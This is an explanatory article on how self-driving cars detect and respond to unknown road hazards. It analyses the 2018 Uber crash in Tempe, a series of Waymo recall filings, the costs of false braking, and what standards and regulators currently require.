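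Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, mentions a "damage score" for objects and the detection of flood water that a car may be unable to cross in its recall filings. The filings give no accuracy for either output and don't mention anomaly segmentation. Waymo may still use it, since a recall filing describes a defect and its remedy, not the whole perception system.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

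On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 110 metres away. The system tracked her until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian.

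| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
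| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. But whenever an object's label changed, the software did not use its positions from before the change.

Suppose a person crossing a road is measured at 0, 1.4 and 2.8 metres from the kerb, one second apart. From these positions, the software can predict that she will be at 4.2 metres a second later. If it discards the first two positions when it changes her label, it can't calculate her speed and may predict that she will stay at 2.8 metres.

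The system's class for unknown objects, "other", made the prediction worse. The software gave these objects no goal, treated them as static, and did not consider them obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. The Tempe crash is a case of unstable classification, not purely of an unknown object, because pedestrians are a known class. But the same rule would undermine a correct rejection, since flagging a deer as unknown does little good if the planner treats it as static.

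The car had enough room to stop for several seconds after the first detection. According to the NTSB, it was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² per second. Braking within those limits from 72 km/h, the car would have needed about 42 metres to stop, 26 while the braking built up and 16 afterwards. At that moment, however, the software had classified the object as a vehicle and expected it to continue along the next lane.

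At 1.5 seconds before the crash, the software planned to steer to the right of an object it had classified as static. By 1.2 seconds, the pedestrian was in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. The software then started "action suppression", a one-second pause in which it held back braking while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. The pause was also meant to give the operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert her when it began. The operator was looking down until about one second before the crash.

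When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed the system to brake fully just to make a collision less severe. The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit the pedestrian at about 63 km/h.

Removing the pause alone would have helped only a little, because the software also limited braking. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres away when the pause began. Braking at once within the software's limits would have reduced the impact speed to about 56 km/h. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². At that rate, it could have stopped in about 21 metres if full braking had taken effect instantly.

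Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake up to the allowed maximum even when a collision is unavoidable. The NTSB also criticised the company's safety culture and its poor oversight of operators, so the software was only part of the cause.

### Waymo's recalls

A US company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The table sorts six Waymo recalls by the part of the system that failed.

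| Hazard | Reported events | Where the failure lay |
|---|---|---|
| Utility pole | 1 collision, May 2024 | assessment of harm, and the map |
| Gates and chains | 16 collisions, December 2022 to December 2024 | detection or response |
| Flooded road | 1 event, April 2026 | response |
| Freeway construction | 13 entries, April and May 2026 | recognition of the closure, priorities in planning, or both |
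| Closed freeway lanes | 11 events, October and November 2026 | recognition and avoidance |
| Officer directing traffic | 1 collision, fixed by November 2026 | response after losing sight of the officer |

The recalls cover between 672 and 4,488 vehicles each, counting every car that ran the affected software, whether or not it had an accident.

The utility pole is the clearest case of a failure to assess harm. A Waymo car without passengers hit the wooden pole at low speed while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions:

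- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear.

The filing doesn't define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do. The system must have detected something there to give the pole a score, so its error was to treat a solid object as harmless. A planner that tries to ignore empty plastic bags risks the same error.

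The blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) discusses how a low score for utility poles got through code review, simulation and road testing. It suggests that the cars probably drove down the middle of alleys without trouble, and that the fault appeared only when one pulled to the side. If so, engineers who counted only collisions in test drives could have missed the fault for a long time. Checking the score of every pole a car passed would have been more likely to reveal it.

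Waymo changed its software and added hard road edges around poles to its map. The map change helps cars avoid permanent objects, but not objects that have just fallen onto the road, such as a mattress.

### Gates, chains and hanging cables

The collisions with gates and chains are harder to diagnose. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded. A chain across a driveway has little surface to reflect laser pulses, so lidar may not detect it reliably. A planner could also discard a correct detection because the map shows an open driveway. None of the 16 collisions injured anyone, and the filing doesn't break them down by cause.

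Waymo installed new software across its fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024. The filing says the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, but gives no collision rate from before or after it. The last collision listed happened on 11 December, while the rollout was still under way, and the filing doesn't state which version that car was running.

Crash reports from 2025 describe collisions with similar objects. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-11546*, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a utility line hanging in its lane. The report lists a speed of 29 mph (47 km/h) and mentions no braking or steering during the approach, which is consistent with a missed detection but doesn't prove one. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-13256*, a car in Atlanta slowed and moved left for a fallen line but still hit it, and the listed speed was 12 mph (19 km/h). The Atlanta car had clearly detected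 something, but it may have wrongly estimated where the cable hung or how much room it needed.

These two reports can't show whether the 2024 update worked, because they don't include the number of cables Waymo cars avoided. They do show why a single recall figure for unknown objects would hide the useful distinction between detecting an object and avoiding it. A benchmark would count the Atlanta cable as found if the system had outlined enough of it, even though the car hit it.

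### Water that the car had detected

The flooded road is the clearest case of a car detecting a possible hazard but not stopping for it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on.

The perception system had already flagged the water, so a better anomaly score would not have prevented this. The planner needed a rule for roads that might be impassable. Slowing down is a reasonable first response because it gives the sensors more time, but the car should then have stopped unless new evidence showed that the water was shallow.

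As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped its cars from operating at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This reduces the cars' exposure to the hazard without improving how they handle it. The approach works for floods because weather forecasts and maps help to predict them, but it doesn't work for hazards such as a fallen mattress, whose location can't be predicted.

### Closed freeway lanes

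Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how its cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026. In Phoenix, six cars did not recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure. According to the report, these seven cars entered because they failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

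A car can detect every cone correctly and still drive into a coned-off lane. Each cone is a separate obstacle with free space beside it, but a row of cones means that the space behind it is closed. An anomaly map would mark the cones but not the closed lane, and a detector that boxed every cone would score full marks for unknown recall. To stay out of the lane, the planner has to treat the row as a lane closure.

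The other possible cause, misplaced priorities, can occur even when perception works perfectly. For example, if a planner assigns a penalty of 10 to passing close to a truck and 5 to entering a coned-off lane, it will choose the closed lane even though the vehicle has recognised both. Raising the penalty for the closed lane to 50 would reverse the choice.

Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. New software recognized construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also used advance information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. The filing says Waymo returned to freeways on 25 June 2026, while Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports a gradual return from late July.

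The problem came back that autumn. Citing the recall documents, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026) quotes a description of the fault in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which covers failures of both perception and planning.

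According to Wilkins, Waymo had updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, so the three incidents on 9 November would mean that the update wasn't enough. But Sataua reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dated an entry by three cars near Burlingame to 5 November, the day before the update. If these are the same three cars, they count as evidence against the update only if the 9 November date is correct.

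The DMV also cited a car that tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic. On 11 November, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. Rivers notes that at the end of November, the recall's only fix was keeping the cars off freeways.

A separate recall, filed the same day, concerned officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, briefly lost sight of the officer and then had a collision. As in Tempe, the car was dealing with a person, which is a known class. Once something blocked its view, the car needed to keep acting on what it had already seen.

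Waymo's overall crash record is good despite these failures. According to company figures reported by Sataua, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. But this figure is a poor measure of how the cars handle unknown objects, which probably cause only a small share of injuries. A car could miss most hanging cables and still have an excellent record. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, adds that the software keeps changing, so results from older miles may not apply to the current system.

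### The cost of braking for nothing

Uber introduced the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. Although the pause was dangerous, the fear was reasonable. If a car brakes hard for a shadow, the vehicle behind may hit it.

Suppose two cars travel at 100 km/h, one second apart, which leaves a gap of about 28 metres. The front car brakes hard, and the driver behind brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later. To avoid a collision, that driver would need a gap of 27.8 m/s × 1.5 s, or about 42 metres.

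US regulators have investigated such braking in ordinary and automated cars. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. In 2024, it began investigating Zoox after two motorcyclists rear-ended test vehicles that had braked suddenly. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles the following year.

You can't calculate a false-alarm rate from complaints and crashes, because nobody knows how many false alarms went unreported. They also rarely show how the software classified what it detected. But they do show why engineers can't simply lower the threshold until a car reacts to every possible obstacle.

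Engineers can make false alarms less disruptive by matching the car's response to the strength of the evidence. Easing off the accelerator for an uncertain object delays the trip by a few seconds and shortens the stopping distance. For example, slowing from 100 to 80 km/h cuts the braking distance at 6 m/s² from 64 metres to 41. The Uber car instead kept most of its speed during the pause while its software checked the hazard.

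### What standards and regulators require

ISO 21448, an international standard, covers hazards that arise even when no component is broken, such as when a network labels a mattress as road. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, through analysis, simulation and road tests, until the remaining risk is acceptable. They set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard doesn't prescribe what share of unknown objects a car must detect.

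UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, comes closer to a test of obstacle detection. Its track tests include a stationary car, a pedestrian and a target that represents a blocked lane. Passing shows that a car can avoid these targets, but it is much weaker evidence that the car can avoid a chain, a pothole or a plank. The tests also don't measure how often a car detects unknown objects in general.

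The collision tests in NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking use vehicle and pedestrian targets, which are both known classes. The rule doesn't test whether a car stops for lost cargo. It does have two tests for false braking, in which a car drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars and the automatic system may add no more than 0.25 g of deceleration.

In its Tempe report, the NTSB criticised the lack of federal safety standards for automated vehicles. It recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety self-assessments, which were voluntary at the time, and that NHTSA evaluate them. Once a company finds a defect, it must describe it in a recall filing, but the description can leave unclear whether a car failed to detect an object or failed to respond to it, as in Waymo's filings.

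Sataua reports that California's freeway ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The reported conditions don't include a numerical target. As with false alarms, showing with 95% confidence that a car handles at least 99% of such encounters would take 299 independent tests without a failure. A regulator would also have to choose which objects to test, since 299 successful tests with cones would be weak evidence that a car can handle chains.
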